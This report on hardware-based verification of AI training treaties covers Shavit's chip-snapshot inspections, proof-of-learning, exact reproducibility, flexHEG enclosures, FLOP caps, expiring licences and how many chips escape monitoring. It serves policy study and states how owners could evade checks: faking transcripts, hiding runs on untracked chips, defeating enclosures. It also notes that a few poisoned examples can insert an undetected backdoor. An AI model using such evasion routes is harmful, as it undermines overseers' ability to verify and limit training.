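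The results depend on how fast the chips run, which is uncertain. Equation 1 assumes full speed, but *OPEN-1B* (Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues, 2026) measured only about 40% of peak speed for standard training software on eight H100s. At that rate a cheater would need more chips, and 100 inspections a month worldwide would be enough to detect a run of Grok 4's size. However, Shavit uses the H100's speed for 16-bit numbers, and according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales*, major laboratories now widely train with 8-bit numbers, which typically doubles the speed and so reduces the number of chips needed. With both corrections, about 200 inspections a month would be needed.

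The stock of chips is also growing. According to Epoch AI's *AI chips*, computing capacity grew 2.6-fold in a year, so the total has probably passed 30 million H100-equivalents since the spring. The number of inspections needed to detect a training run of a given size rises in proportion to the stock. Because the stock mixes fast and slow chips, a cheater could use fewer chips by training on the fastest ones. Inspectors could compensate by choosing fast chips more often.

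### How many inspectors

In 2023, Shavit estimated how many inspectors would be needed worldwide several years later. He assumed there would be 10 million AI chips, more than five times the global stock of 2022, each three times as fast as an H100. Inspectors would have to examine roughly 232,000 chips a year to have a 90% chance of detecting a training run of about 10²⁵ FLOP within 30 days of its end. He supposed that one inspector could check at least 1,000 chips a year, especially if owners brought them to a central site, so the work would take about 232 inspectors. The International Atomic Energy Agency had 280 in 2021.

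The stock he imagined is equivalent to 30 million H100s, which is close to the real figure in late 2026, but his threshold is now a fiftieth of the largest known run. On the same assumption about inspectors' speed, it would take three inspectors to check the world stock of spring 2026 for runs of Grok 4's size, and 15 to check it for runs of 10²⁶ FLOP. The choice of threshold therefore matters far more than the number of chips. If dangerous abilities become possible at 10²⁵ FLOP, the verifier would again need a staff of hundreds.

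The estimate covers the people who examine chips but not those who would check the transcripts, and checking transcripts is likely to be the harder job. At three snapshots per chip, even 250 inspections a month would produce about 750 snapshots for owners to explain.

### Checking a transcript without repeating the run

A verifier could check a transcript by training the model again and seeing whether the same weights come out. This would take as much computing as the original run, so the verifier would need a data centre to match every developer's.

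A method called proof-of-learning, which Hengrui Jia and colleagues proposed in 2021, needs much less. They designed it to help developers prove that a model was their own. As Shavit describes it, the verifier first checks that the initial weights look random, then picks several pairs of neighboring checkpoints, k training steps apart. For each pair it starts from the earlier checkpoint, Wᵢ, and trains for k steps on the data that the transcript lists. This produces new weights, W′ᵢ₊ₖ, and the verifier tests whether

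‖Wᵢ₊ₖ − W′ᵢ₊ₖ‖ < ε

The left side is the distance between the claimed weights and the recomputed ones, and ε is a small tolerance. *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (2023) instead compares this distance with how far the weights moved during the segment. A distance of 0.01 is trivial if the weights moved by 10, but suspicious if they moved by 0.02.

The number of segments a verifier must retrain depends on what it is looking for. Suppose a transcript has 1,000 segments and the verifier picks them at random. If the owner hid a large amount of forbidden training by falsifying 300 segments, retraining seven gives the verifier a more than 90% chance of finding a false one. If the owner falsified only ten, the verifier has to retrain about 205, or a fifth of the run, for a 90% chance. Segment checks therefore work much better for enforcing a rule about the overall kind of training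 than for finding a few poisoned examples.

Verifiers can try to improve on choosing segments at random. One proposal was to retrain the segments in which the weights changed most. Later researchers built false transcripts that got past the original procedure, and *Reclaiming the Digital Commons* (2023) concluded that no method yet had a formal guarantee of security. Tests that need less computation than retraining can also help identify suspicious segments. *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* proposes checking for odd jumps in the model's error on held-out data, and Scher and Thiergart list a test of whether each checkpoint has memorized the data it supposedly saw most recently.

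A treaty verifier faces a more difficult opponent than the one proof-of-learning was designed to stop. Jia and colleagues worried about a thief who had the final weights and a jumbled set of training data and wanted to avoid the cost of training. A state that trained the model itself has the true transcript to work from, and it might spend more on a fake transcript than it spent on the training run.

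Shavit's proposal needs a check that he calls a "proof of training transcript", and he defines its strength by two amounts of time. The verifier must complete the check within time J. Any attempt to fake a transcript in less than time F must have only a small chance of passing. A useful protocol has a small J and an F so large that cheating isn't worthwhile. Shavit offers no protocol with a proven F and leaves the search for one to future work.

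He proposes some rules that would make faking harder. Every run would have to generate its initial weights from a short seed by a known formula, so that an owner couldn't split a forbidden run into several short ones and claim that each started from fresh weights. The owner could also have the firmware save a hash of its settings and data before training. This would keep the owner from inventing data to fit a snapshot, because it would have committed to the data before knowing what the snapshot would contain. Verifiers could also keep some of their tests secret, as the International Atomic Energy Agency does, so that an owner would have to submit its transcript without knowing all the tests they would run.

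Committing to data in advance doesn't work for reinforcement learning, because the model produces much of its own training data by attempting tasks. Shavit acknowledged this in 2023, and the problem has become more serious as reinforcement learning has grown more important.

### Why the same training gives different weights

The tolerance ε is necessary because two computers given the same program and data usually end up with slightly different weights. Computers round the result of almost every operation, so the order in which numbers are added can change the total. Suppose a machine that keeps three significant digits adds 100, 0.4 and 0.4. Adding from left to right gives 100, because 100.4 is rounded down to 100 each time. Adding the two 0.4s first gives 0.8, and 100 + 0.8 rounds to 101. A GPU splits long sums into thousands of pieces, and different models of GPU split them differently.

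Donaghy and colleagues describe several other causes. Some chips multiply and add in one step and round once, while others round twice. Apple's GPUs treat extremely small numbers as zero, but Nvidia's keep them by default. Each maker has its own random number generator. The order of the training data can also change with the number of GPUs. Many training programs offer a deterministic mode, but this only ensures that the same machine gives the same result each time, so a verifier with different hardware could still get a different result.

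Small differences grow over many steps, and a verifier that tolerates honest errors may also tolerate some dishonest changes. Donaghy and colleagues note that a few data points can be enough to insert a backdoor, and that approximate checks could miss it.

### Exact reproduction in 2026

The company Gensyn trained a model, Open-1B, that anyone can check exactly. It has 1.6 billion weights and took 80,957 training steps on 48 H100s. An auditor can repeat any step on a single Nvidia GPU, an Apple computer or an ordinary processor, and should get the same result down to the last bit. On every device, the software adds numbers in a fixed order, treats tiny numbers as zero, and computes each random number from the seed and its position in the sequence. The auditor's machine does the calculations one after another that the cluster's GPUs did in parallel. No single auditor could repeat the whole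 run, so many people would check different steps and combine their results.

This exactness made training on the full cluster about five times slower than with standard software, not counting the roughly six seconds needed to hash the model's state at each step. Partly because of this slowdown, Open-1B was trained on a tenth as much text as a comparable open model, and it scores worse on tests. The run was also tiny by current standards. By the usual rule of six operations per weight for each word fragment, it took about 4 × 10²¹ FLOP, less than a hundred-thousandth of what Grok 4's training used.

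Other work suggests that the slowdown can be reduced. *CertiSum* (2026) presents a method for training with 4-bit numbers, which have so few digits that a chip can often add their products without rounding. The order of addition then doesn't affect the result. The method detects when this is the case and otherwise uses slower, exact calculations. It produced identical results on AMD and Nvidia GPUs and with different ways of dividing the work between chips, and was often faster than ordinary 16-bit training. That comparison is a little flattering, since 4-bit training is normally faster anyway, but the method is still a big improvement on a fivefold slowdown. The paper lists audits of training on different chips as one use.

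Developers have their own reasons to want repeatable training, such as finding bugs. According to *Taming Bitwise Behavior in GPU Kernels with Tensor Core* (2026), the system that trained DeepSeek-V4, a leading Chinese model, is deterministic from end to end. The same paper reports that fixing the order of sums when running a language model reduces the speed of matrix multiplication by about 20%. *Hawkeye* (2026) instead tries to let a verifier reproduce a GPU's matrix arithmetic exactly on an ordinary processor. If this works for a developer's chips, the developer wouldn't have to change how it trains, but ordinary processors are much slower, so they could check only short segments.

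Exact reproduction would make Shavit's design considerably stronger. The verifier could set ε to zero and compare short hashes instead of terabytes of weights. It could also recompute the shard behind a snapshot from the nearest checkpoint, so the owner might not have to store every shard. In reinforcement learning, it could in principle regenerate the model's attempts from the weights and the random seed, at least for tasks that don't involve the live internet or anything else that changes. The audit of Open-1B covers only pretraining, so this has yet to be shown for reinforcement learning. An exact match for one run also wouldn't rule out a second, undeclared run, so the verifier would still need the snapshots on the chips.

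### Keeping data and weights private

A developer won't hand its weights and training data to a rival government. It could limit the exposure by revealing only what a particular check requires. *Protecting the integrity of the training procedure of neural networks* (2020) describes a scheme in which the developer publishes hashes of its data and intermediate models, then discloses only the data for the segments the verifier chooses. Most of the data stay secret, but checking more segments means revealing more. The verifier also sees the model's weights at each checkpoint it tests, which is unacceptable if the weights are the main secret.

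Shavit therefore proposes checking in a neutral data centre that both sides trust, with no connection to the outside world and no permanent storage. The owner first gives the verifier only hashes of its transcripts. After the verifier chooses which segments to test, the owner brings the actual data and weights to the neutral site. The computers there check whether these match the hashes, retrain the segments and report a pass or a failure. They can then run agreed programs to see whether the training broke a rule, for example by testing the final model or searching a random sample of the data.

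The verifier learns the test results and a few basic facts, such as the distance between checkpoints. A single pass or failure reveals very little, but the verifier could learn a lot from thousands of cleverly chosen tests, so an owner would probably insist on approving each test program first.

Scher and Thiergart call such mutually trusted computers "a tall order". Each side must believe that the machines compute correctly and leak nothing, which is the original problem of trusting the chips, but for far fewer of them. The site may also need every type of chip that developers use, because different types round differently. Methods such as *CertiSum* could remove that requirement for some chips. Zero-knowledge proofs, which show that a statement is true without revealing anything else, would remove the need for a neutral site. In 2023 Shavit judged them too slow for long stretches of training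 on large models, but usable for smaller tasks such as proving the distance between two checkpoints.

### The chain of guarantees

The 90% in the examples is only the chance that inspectors pick a chip with evidence on it. Catching the cheater also requires several other steps to succeed. Shavit lays out the sequence, and each step depends on an assumption that could be false.

1. **A large forbidden run has to use chips that the verifier knows about.** This fails if the owner has enough untracked or exempted chips to train on those instead.
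2. **Those chips save snapshots of the weights.** This fails if the approved firmware has a backdoor that turns off the recording, or if the owner can make it record the wrong part of memory. Shavit notes that a verifier may suspect the chipmaker of helping the owner to do this.
3. **If the owner deletes or falsifies the records, inspectors will sooner or later examine a chip that shows it.** This fails if someone finds a way to tamper with chips that leaves no visible damage. It also fails if the owner can predict which chips the inspectors will choose, since it could keep the forbidden run off them.
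4. **The transcript that the owner supplies for each snapshot is the true one.** This fails if the owner can make a false transcript that passes the tests. No one has proved that this is hard for an owner who knows the real transcript, so it is the least secure link on paper, especially for reinforcement learning.
5. **A true transcript of a forbidden run reveals the violation.** This fails if the rule concerns something that the agreed programs can't measure, such as an ability that the tests don't bring out. It also fails if the two sides can't agree on a neutral site where the programs can run.

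An owner can also block verification openly by refusing an inspection or failing to produce a transcript. Shavit would treat either as a sign of guilt, as in a financial audit, but that deters the owner only if the other parties are willing to act on the refusal or failure.

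## Chips that enforce rules instead of recording activity

Shavit's snapshots help inspectors find a forbidden training run, often only after it has finished. Stronger designs are meant to stop the run before it produces a model. The chip, or a device sealed in with it, checks a rule while the chip is working and halts or slows the chip when it reaches the rule's limit.

### Inside a flexHEG chip

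*Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2024) proposes sealing each AI chip in an enclosure with a second, much smaller processor. All instructions and data entering or leaving the chip pass through this secure processor, which can read, encrypt or block them. Its firmware contains the rules, and an update can change them after the chip has left the factory. The rules could include a cap on the FLOP in a training run, a limit on dataset size, and a requirement to run certain tests during training.

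*Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) calls a device in this position an interlock. Its main attraction is that a government would need to understand and trust only the secure processor, which is simple enough to examine, and not the inside of the AI chip. This works well for rules about which chips exchange data. A rule about the amount of computation also requires measuring what the chip did. The secure processor could read the chip's own counters, but then the government would have to trust the chip. It could instead inspect the code sent to the chip, estimate the work from power consumption, or recompute a random sample of the results. For recomputation, Petrie and Aarne would like the secure processor to be fast enough to repeat the work of one of the 192 computing units on an Nvidia Blackwell chip.

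The enclosure keeps the owner from rewiring the hardware inside. Its walls can, for example, contain a mesh of fine conductors. Cutting or drilling through the mesh changes its electrical resistance, and the device responds by erasing its secret keys so that nobody can use them to sign false statements. In the 2024 design, the device also destroys the AI chip. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) makes destroying the chip optional.

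An enclosure that shows marks of tampering is enough to deter an adversary that wants to cheat secretly, but not a state that has decided to break the agreement openly. Against that state, the chip has to stop working before anyone can remove the controls. Petrie and Aarne suggest capacitors that send a surge of voltage through the chip, microscopic fuses throughout its circuits, or nanothermite, a material that burns hot enough to ruin the circuits. *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees (flexHEG)* (2024), a memo from the same project, considers a self-destruct mechanism that triggers automatically when the power runs out. Chips with this mechanism would need a power supply even during shipping.

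Sealed enclosures are hard to use in data centres. A Blackwell chip gives off up to 1,200 watts of heat, so air or coolant has to pass through the enclosure wall without leaving a way in for tools. Repairs are also frequent. Meta's Llama 3 training run on 16,000 H100s had 466 interruptions in 54 days, and hardware faults caused most of the unexpected ones. Sealing a whole rack with some spare chips inside would reduce the need to open it, but an attacker who defeated one enclosure would gain access to many chips.

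It is also unclear how much protection an enclosure can give. Petrie and Aarne found only four devices on sale with the highest rating under FIPS 140, a US standard for hardware that guards secret keys. Nobody has publicly broken any of these devices, but Petrie and Aarne think a state could probably defeat the best enclosures that exist today. They could not estimate the cost per chip of such an attack, which a verifier would most want to know.

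The secure processor's hardware plans and firmware would be public. An owner could compile each update from the source code and compare it with the version it received, and could review any information before it left the device. The parties could scan randomly chosen chips to check that factories had followed the plans. Each enclosure could also contain three secure processors from different manufacturers and act on the majority's result, so that a backdoor in one could not change the outcome alone.

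### A FLOP cap, from treaty to cluster

Suppose five governments agree that no training run may exceed 10²⁶ FLOP. Petrie and Aarne's design could enforce the cap as follows.

1. Engineers write the cap into the secure processor's firmware. The governments examine the code and sign it. The chips accept an update only if it carries enough signatures, for instance four of the five.
2. Some owners might prefer not to install the update. The chips therefore need a fresh licence at regular intervals, and each licence specifies the oldest firmware version it allows. A chip with older firmware stops working.
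3. A developer who wants to start a run switches all its chips off and on again, which clears their memory. Each secure processor creates a new session number and sets that session's FLOP count to zero.
4. The developer declares which chips will exchange data. Their secure processors share encryption keys, and chips outside the group can't read the traffic.
5. Whenever a chip sends data, its secure processor attaches a log of every session that could have contributed to the data, with a FLOP count for each. The receiving processor adds any new sessions to its own log. If a session is already there, it keeps the higher count.
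6. When the counts in a chip's log add up to 10²⁶, the secure processor halts the chip.
7. If the run ends earlier, the developer can export the weights with a signed copy of the log. Anyone who trains them further then has a record of the computation they already contain.

The log keeps sessions separate to avoid counting the same work twice. Suppose chip A performs 2,000 operations and sends the result to chip B, which performs 1,000 more and sends its result back. With a single running total, B would report 3,000, and A would add this to its 2,000 and get 5,000. With separate entries, A has 2,000 for itself and 1,000 for B, which gives the correct total of 3,000. For a million chips, the log takes up only about 30 megabytes.

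The obvious way to cheat is to stop training just below the cap, save the weights, and load them into a supposedly new run disguised as ordinary data. Petrie and Aarne propose two safeguards. An auditor could inspect samples of all outside data and certify its hash, or the secure processor could accept data only if its hash had been on record for some months. With a three-month delay, a developer who wanted to reach 10²⁷ FLOP in steps of 10²⁶ would need at least 30 months. But the delay would also slow down honest developers who want to train on recent data, and the audits would bring back some of the inspection that automatic enforcement was supposed to replace.

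Reinforcement learning leaves a smaller gap. If all the attempts a chip generates at a task fail and it sends nothing to other chips, their logs never include its work.

Enforcing more sophisticated rules would require much more information than a FLOP count. To recognize reinforcement learning, for example, the secure processors might have to reconstruct the sequence of operations across the whole cluster. Petrie and Aarne roughly estimate that a full record of operations on 100,000 chips would grow by a gigabyte every second, too much for any single secure processor to analyze. They think the processors could share the analysis, but nobody has yet developed reliable tests for most of these rules.

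Encryption also uses computing power. Petrie and Aarne estimate that encrypting everything an H100 sends over NVLink, Nvidia's fast connection between GPUs, would take about 3% of the chip's computing power. Encrypting all traffic between the chip and its memory would take 11%, though designs that keep the memory inside the enclosure may not need this. They guess that owners would accept an overhead of 1–2% in ordinary circumstances, 5% to satisfy regulations, and 20% only with strong political backing. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, notes that nobody has published the total performance loss from passing all of a chip's data through a secure processor.

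### Licences that expire

A simpler design stops the chip unless someone keeps renewing its permission to run. In a 2024 report, the RAND Corporation, a US research organization, described a version called offline licensing, in which a GPU drops to 1% of its normal performance when its licence runs out. According to Ansari, RAND compared this to Intel On Demand, a commercial product that lets customers pay to unlock features of their processors.

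*Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (Petrie 2025) gives the most detailed circuit design. The chip generates a random number, which the owner passes to a licensing authority. The authority signs a licence for that number. The chip checks the signature and adds to a usage allowance, which falls by one with every operation, and the chip stops when the allowance reaches zero. Each licence is valid for only one random number, so the owner can't use it twice. The chip never has to be online, since a courier could carry the numbers and licences on a storage device.

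Existing chips could do something similar in firmware. *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls* (2024) describes a design that relies on the chip to reject both modified firmware and older versions without the restriction. But an attacker with physical access to the chip may be able to make it accept firmware it should reject, by disturbing its voltage at the moment it checks a signature. Petrie's circuit therefore repeats the licence check in thousands of small blocks across the chip. Each block controls a function the chip needs, such as addition or the routing of data, and an attacker would have to disable most of the blocks without damaging those functions. Ten thousand blocks would occupy about 0.5% of an H100.

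A licence by itself gives the verifier no information about what the chip is computing. The authority could make renewal depend on other evidence, such as a satisfactory inspection, but the owner could still misuse the chip until the current licence expired. In 90 days, 100,000 H100s at full speed can perform 7.8 × 10²⁶ FLOP, which is more than Grok 4's training run used. In seven days they can perform about 6 × 10²⁵. Short licences are therefore much safer for the verifier, but they are more work for the owner and leave less time to fix a failure in the licensing system. *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls* also warns that owners could save up licences. It proposes issuing new ones only after a chip has attested that it used the old ones.

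A licence must count something the hardware can measure. *Resourced Authority* (2026), which applies licences to AI agents in use, lists FLOP, running time and the number of words or word fragments processed as workable units.

A chip can also enforce rules by slowing down instead of stopping completely. *Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance* (Ma, Forzani et al., 2026) simulated an Nvidia A100 with parts of its memory system restricted. Cutting one of its caches to an eighth of its size made the chip 80% slower at processing a language model's prompt but hardly any slower at generating the answer. Making the same cache eight times slower to respond had roughly the opposite effect. The paper proposes these controls for restraining misbehaving AI systems and tests them on inference, so it's not yet known how well they would limit training.

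### Limits on linking chips

Large training runs need fast connections, so another option is to let each chip communicate at full speed only within a small approved group, or pod, and slowly with all other chips. RAND called its 2024 version the "Fixed Set". The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a think tank in Washington, discussed a limit of 1 gigabyte per second outside the pod, an idea from a request for comment by the US export control agency.

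For comparison, an H100's NVLink connections carry 900 gigabytes per second. At that speed, an H100 could send all 80 gigabytes of its memory in under a tenth of a second, but at 1 gigabyte per second it would need 80 seconds. A training run that exchanged this much data at every update would spend nearly all its time on transfers at the slower speed.

This limit is much less intrusive than a FLOP cap because nobody needs to know what the chips are computing. However, it assumes that large runs will keep needing constant communication. In newer training methods, separate groups of chips work alone for many steps before combining their results. Ansari reports that startups have trained models with up to 10 billion weights this way, across continents and over ordinary internet connections, though these models are small by frontier standards. Developers have also adapted to slower connections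 when training larger models. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained its V3 model, which has 671 billion weights, in 56 days on 2,048 H800s, a version of the H100 with about half the NVLink bandwidth. Its engineers partly made up for the slower links by overlapping communication with computation, although that restriction was much milder than 1 gigabyte per second.

Owners could also add hidden devices that bridge two pods. FlexHEG would make this harder because the secure processors could encrypt data so that only chips in the approved group could use it. Ansari rates speed limits built into chips as speculative, and found no study of which limit would block frontier training without restricting legitimate scientific computing.

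### What came after the 2024 reports

American export controls prompted the RAND and CNAS reports. RAND sought technical features that would let the government exempt some chips from the controls. CNAS estimated that leading chip companies would need 18 months to four years to develop secure on-chip mechanisms, and that another four years would pass before enough chips had them.

Neither report led to a chip with such controls, but both influenced later research. Survival and Flourishing Fund's *Application Announcement* (2024) cited both reports as examples when it invited proposals for flexHEG research. Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2024 Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees (flexHEGs)* (2024) lists $4.1 million in recommended grants, including about $1.2 million for the engineering company Amodo Design and about $1.3 million in total for two projects at the company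 Earendil.

The flexHEG memo of August 2024 predicted that a consolidated effort could produce compelling prototypes by the end of 2025. Its goal was for every component to reach level 7 on a common nine-level scale of technological readiness, which is roughly a working prototype in realistic conditions. Ansari's survey in April 2026 put flexHEG at level 2 or 3, his category for plausible ideas without working prototypes.

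Some partial prototypes exist or are in development. In 2024 Petrie and colleagues reported work on a demonstration unit made from ordinary components for under $5,000, most of it for the AI processor. The unit was not meant to meet the full security requirements. Petrie and Aarne mention another prototype that monitors power consumption.

Lucid Computing's *Building an adversarial testbed for AI verification in Europe* describes what may be the most ambitious current project. The company plans to equip two servers, containing 16 H100s in total, with a module that checks the firmware before the server starts and a network card that restricts and logs traffic. A government-funded research institute will then try to defeat the system, using a test plan that Lucid can't see in advance, and the results will be published even if the attacks succeed. The project is due to take 18 months. It is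 mostly about verification, with enforcement limited to the network. Lucid says it is "not a treaty-grade verification stack", and nobody has yet worked out how to scale from two servers to 100,000 chips.

A shortage of money probably contributed to the missed target. Petrie and Aarne estimate that a working flexHEG would cost $10 million to $100 million, and the 2024 grants covered less than half of even the low figure. Their four main projects would take a total of roughly 50 to 90 person-years, not counting the work of combining the results. In *Faster AI Diffusion Through Hardware-Based Verification*, Ammann and Dalrymple, who both worked on the 2024 design, ask for a public research programme modeled on DARPA, the US military's research agency.

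Even with more money, deployment would take years. Petrie and Aarne wanted flexHEG ready by 2027, in time for the big data centres planned for this decade. If it is easy to add to existing machines, they think deployment could take two to four years. If chipmakers have to build it into new chips, they expect 3.7 to 7.9 years before those chips displace older ones in frontier development, which means between 2030 and 2034 for a chipmaker that began today. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) points out that older chips would meanwhile continue to operate with limited guarantees or none.

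### Prevention and the power to stop a rival's computers

Enforcement is most valuable when detection would come too late. Recording won't stop a state that wants a forbidden model more than it fears the penalty, but a chip that halts training at the cap would. Automatic enforcement could also require less disclosure, because a secure processor can check a rule itself and sign a statement that the run complied. The owner might then not have to show a rival its training transcripts.

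On the other hand, enforcement needs much stronger hardware than recording does. A cheater trying to evade snapshots has to tamper with thousands of chips and hide every trace from inspectors, while a state that has openly left the agreement has nothing to hide. It could assign thousands of engineers to defeating the enforcement, and if they found a flaw in the firmware, they could use it on every chip in the country. So unless the enclosure is better than anything on sale today, enforcement is weakest against the state it is most needed for.

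Such chips also give someone the power to stop another country's computers. With expiring licences, this wouldn't require a command, because the chips would stop if the authority let their licences expire. Ansari expects many states to find this unacceptable. An attacker who destroyed every copy of the licence-signing key could disable all the chips permanently, so Petrie recommends several backups in different places. Petrie and Aarne also worry about a hidden function that introduces small errors into a rival's computations. They compare this to Stuxnet, the computer worm that sabotaged Iran's uranium centrifuges.

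The designers' main safeguard is to require several governments to approve each change to the rules. Petrie and colleagues also suggest a fallback that nobody can revoke. An owner who objected to a new rule could always return to a minimal one, such as a limit on the number of linked chips. This would limit the damage from a hostile update, but if someone found a security flaw in the fallback firmware, nobody could force owners to replace it. And if the fallback left the chips fast enough to be useful, a state that broke the agreement could use them too.

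FlexHEG hardware could also be used only for verification. Its enclosure would show tampering without destroying the chip, and owners could refuse updates. Petrie and Aarne think a basic enclosure like this could be ready in one to three years. Verification alone looks like the more realistic first step for rival states, because neither side would have to accept a switch that the other might control. It would not be enough if one forbidden run could do irreversible harm, which would make the argument for enforcement much stronger.

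The table compares the designs. Each conclusion applies only to chips that have the mechanism, so it also depends on the verifier knowing about nearly all the AI chips that matter.

| Design | What a verifier could conclude | Main conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Attestation alone | A particular chip had loaded approved firmware when the challenge arrived. | The chip's secret key has not leaked, its maker is honest, and nobody has tampered with the chip. |
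| Recorded snapshots | A forbidden run would probably have come to light within the agreed period. | Tampering leaves visible marks, inspectors can examine randomly chosen chips, and owners can't fake transcripts. |
| Expiring licences | Chips will stop or slow down within a known time if renewals end. Their use remains unknown unless renewal depends on other evidence. | Owners can't bypass the check or save up licences, and the signing key is safe from theft and loss. |
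| Interconnect limits | Only a limited number of chips can work together at high speed. | Nobody has bridged the groups, and large runs still need fast links. |
| FlexHEG with a FLOP cap | No run has passed the cap, and none can while the controls hold. | The enclosure withstands a state's laboratories, the FLOP counts are accurate, outside data is audited or delayed, and the secure processor has no backdoor. |

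## Putting the firmware on every GPU in the world

All the designs described so far work only on chips that carry the firmware and that the verifier knows about. The number of unmonitored chips therefore determines how large a run someone could hide. Shavit acknowledges that his system can't reliably detect runs small enough to train on older chips and ordinary computers. In 2023 he was worried about the hundreds of thousands of AI chips already sold. Epoch AI estimates that by the end of 2024, Nvidia had sold about 3.6 million H100s and H200s alone.

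### How large a run could stay hidden

The size of a hidden run is a simple product:

FLOP = N × a × u × t

Here N is the number of untracked chips, a is the FLOP one chip can perform in a day at full speed, u is the share of that speed it reaches in practice, and t is the length of the run in days.

Suppose a state runs 100,000 untracked H100s for 100 days. At full speed an H100 performs 8.64 × 10¹⁹ FLOP a day, and Donaghy and colleagues measured about 40% of full speed with standard software. At that rate, the run totals 3.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP.

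That is about 70% of the computation that went into Grok 4. Some newer models took more. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, cites a New York Times figure of nearly 10²⁷ calculations for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, so the hidden run would be a little over a third as large. But the same 100,000 chips could complete 10²⁶ FLOP in 29 days, and most of the Claude models released in 2026 needed less computation than that.

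### The world's stock of AI chips

The coverage needed depends on how many chips exist. According to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), companies had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, roughly three times the total a year earlier. Chips take weeks or months to install, so perhaps only 16 million of these were running by then.

Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that the capacity added each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. If that rate continues, 2026 would add about 33 million H100-equivalents, bringing the total to just over 50 million by the end of the year. This extrapolation is consistent with Epoch AI's finding that total capacity grew 2.6-fold in a year.

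Five companies designed most of the chips sold in the last quarter of 2025, according to figures from Voronoi:

| Designer | H100-equivalents shipped, Q4 2025 | Share of the five |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | 2.96 million | 66% |
| Google | 976,000 | 22% |
| AMD | 226,000 | 5% |
| Amazon | 221,000 | 5% |
| Huawei | 132,000 | 3% |

A rule that applied only to Nvidia would have missed a third of this new capacity, and that share may be growing. Epoch AI estimates that Broadcom, which produces Google's chips, shipped 2 million H100-equivalents of them in its third fiscal quarter of 2026, twice as many as in the quarter before. Each designer has its own firmware and signing key, so at least five companies would have to write and sign a recording version of their firmware.

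Even very high coverage leaves enough unmonitored GPUs for a large training run. The next table assumes that the world has 50 million H100-equivalents and that a cheater controls all the unmonitored ones and uses them for 100 days at 40% of full speed.

| Share of capacity with the firmware | H100-equivalents without it | Largest hidden run, in FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 5 million | 1.7 × 10²⁸ |
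| 99% | 500,000 | 1.7 × 10²⁷ |
| 99.9% | 50,000 | 1.7 × 10²⁶ |
| 99.99% | 5,000 | 1.7 × 10²⁵ |

If the firmware were on 99% of chips, the other 1% could still train a model with more computation than GPT-6 Astra used. To rule out a hidden run of 10²⁶ FLOP, the firmware would have to be on all but 29,000 H100-equivalents, or 99.94% of the stock. If the run could last a year, about 8,000 H100-equivalents would be enough to complete it.

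These are worst cases, because many different owners would hold the unmonitored chips. An H100 draws up to 700 watts, and a data centre typically draws about twice as much as its chips, so a hidden site with 500,000 H100s would need some 700 megawatts. Epoch AI lists the largest data centre it knew of in mid-2026 at about 1.1 gigawatts, and a rival could probably spot a site approaching that size by satellite. A site with 50,000 H100s would need only 70 megawatts and could more easily pass for an ordinary data centre. The firmware is therefore most useful for training runs too small to find by satellite, but its coverage has to be nearly complete for those runs.

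### How long replacement would take

If only new chips carried the firmware, their share of the world's capacity would rise as production continued. Let R be the rate of production when the first such chips go on sale, in H100-equivalents a year, and let g be the factor by which production grows each year. After n years, the capacity with the firmware is

R × (gⁿ − 1) / ln g

Suppose that every new chip has the firmware from the start of 2027, when the old stock is 50 million chips and production is about 50 million a year. The new chips will make up 90% of the total when there are nine times as many of them as old ones.

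- If production keeps growing 2.5-fold a year, the new chips reach 90% after 2.4 years and 99% after 4.9 years.
- If growth slows to 1.5-fold, they take 3.8 years to reach 90% and 9.2 years to reach 99%.
- If production stops growing, they take nine years to reach 90%, or less if many of the old chips have worn out by then.

The fastest case may be optimistic, because Epoch AI sees no guarantee that spending on AI chips and data centres will keep growing rapidly after 2026. That spending is approaching $1 trillion a year and already takes up most of the operating profits of the companies leading the construction.

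If existing security features weren't good enough, chipmakers would also have to develop new hardware first, for which CNAS allowed 18 months to four years. Adding the fastest replacement time gives a total of roughly four to six and a half years, which is within Petrie and Aarne's range for chips with built-in guarantees.

Reaching 90% coverage is less of an achievement than it sounds, because the old chips still exist. Their share falls from 100% to 10% only because the total number of chips has grown tenfold. If a treaty fixed its limit at 10²⁶ FLOP, the 50 million old chips would be as dangerous in 2029 as in 2027, apart from those that had failed. Waiting for old chips to be replaced works better for a rule that covers only the very largest training runs, with a threshold that rises as the frontier moves. Under a fixed limit, someone has to find the old chips and update, monitor or scrap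 them.

### Older chips and what an update could fix

Fortunately, chip sales have grown so fast that the last two years of shipments make up a large majority of all capacity, according to Epoch AI. Nvidia's chips from the H100 onwards already have signed start-up and attestation. Nvidia could write recording firmware for them and distribute it as an update, and a verifier could then require every declared chip to attest that the update was installed. This could take months instead of years. The same may be possible for AMD's and Huawei's recent chips, if their security features work as described.

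A firmware update can't add a root of trust or a secret key to a chip built without them. It also can't add tamper-evident packaging, so inspectors would be less likely to notice that an owner had interfered with an older chip. And it has no effect on a chip that its owner never declares or updates.

Nvidia's A100s are the largest group of chips likely to need more than an update, because they predate the confidential computing system that Nvidia introduced with their successor, the H100. Epoch AI estimates that from 2022 to the end of 2023, Nvidia sold about a million A100s and A800s (a version for the Chinese market), with a combined capacity of 320,000 H100s. That is well under 1% of today's stock, but a single owner who collected them all could perform 1.1 × 10²⁷ FLOP in 100 days.

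Shavit suggests permanently attaching each chip that lacks attestation to a main processor that has it, and letting the processor manage the recording. Another option would be to buy the old chips and destroy them, though finding them would probably be harder than paying for them. A million A100s would have cost $12 billion when new, using Epoch AI's figure of $12,000 each. That is a little over 1% of what the industry now spends on AI hardware and buildings in a year.

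### Smuggled chips, gaming cards and small sites

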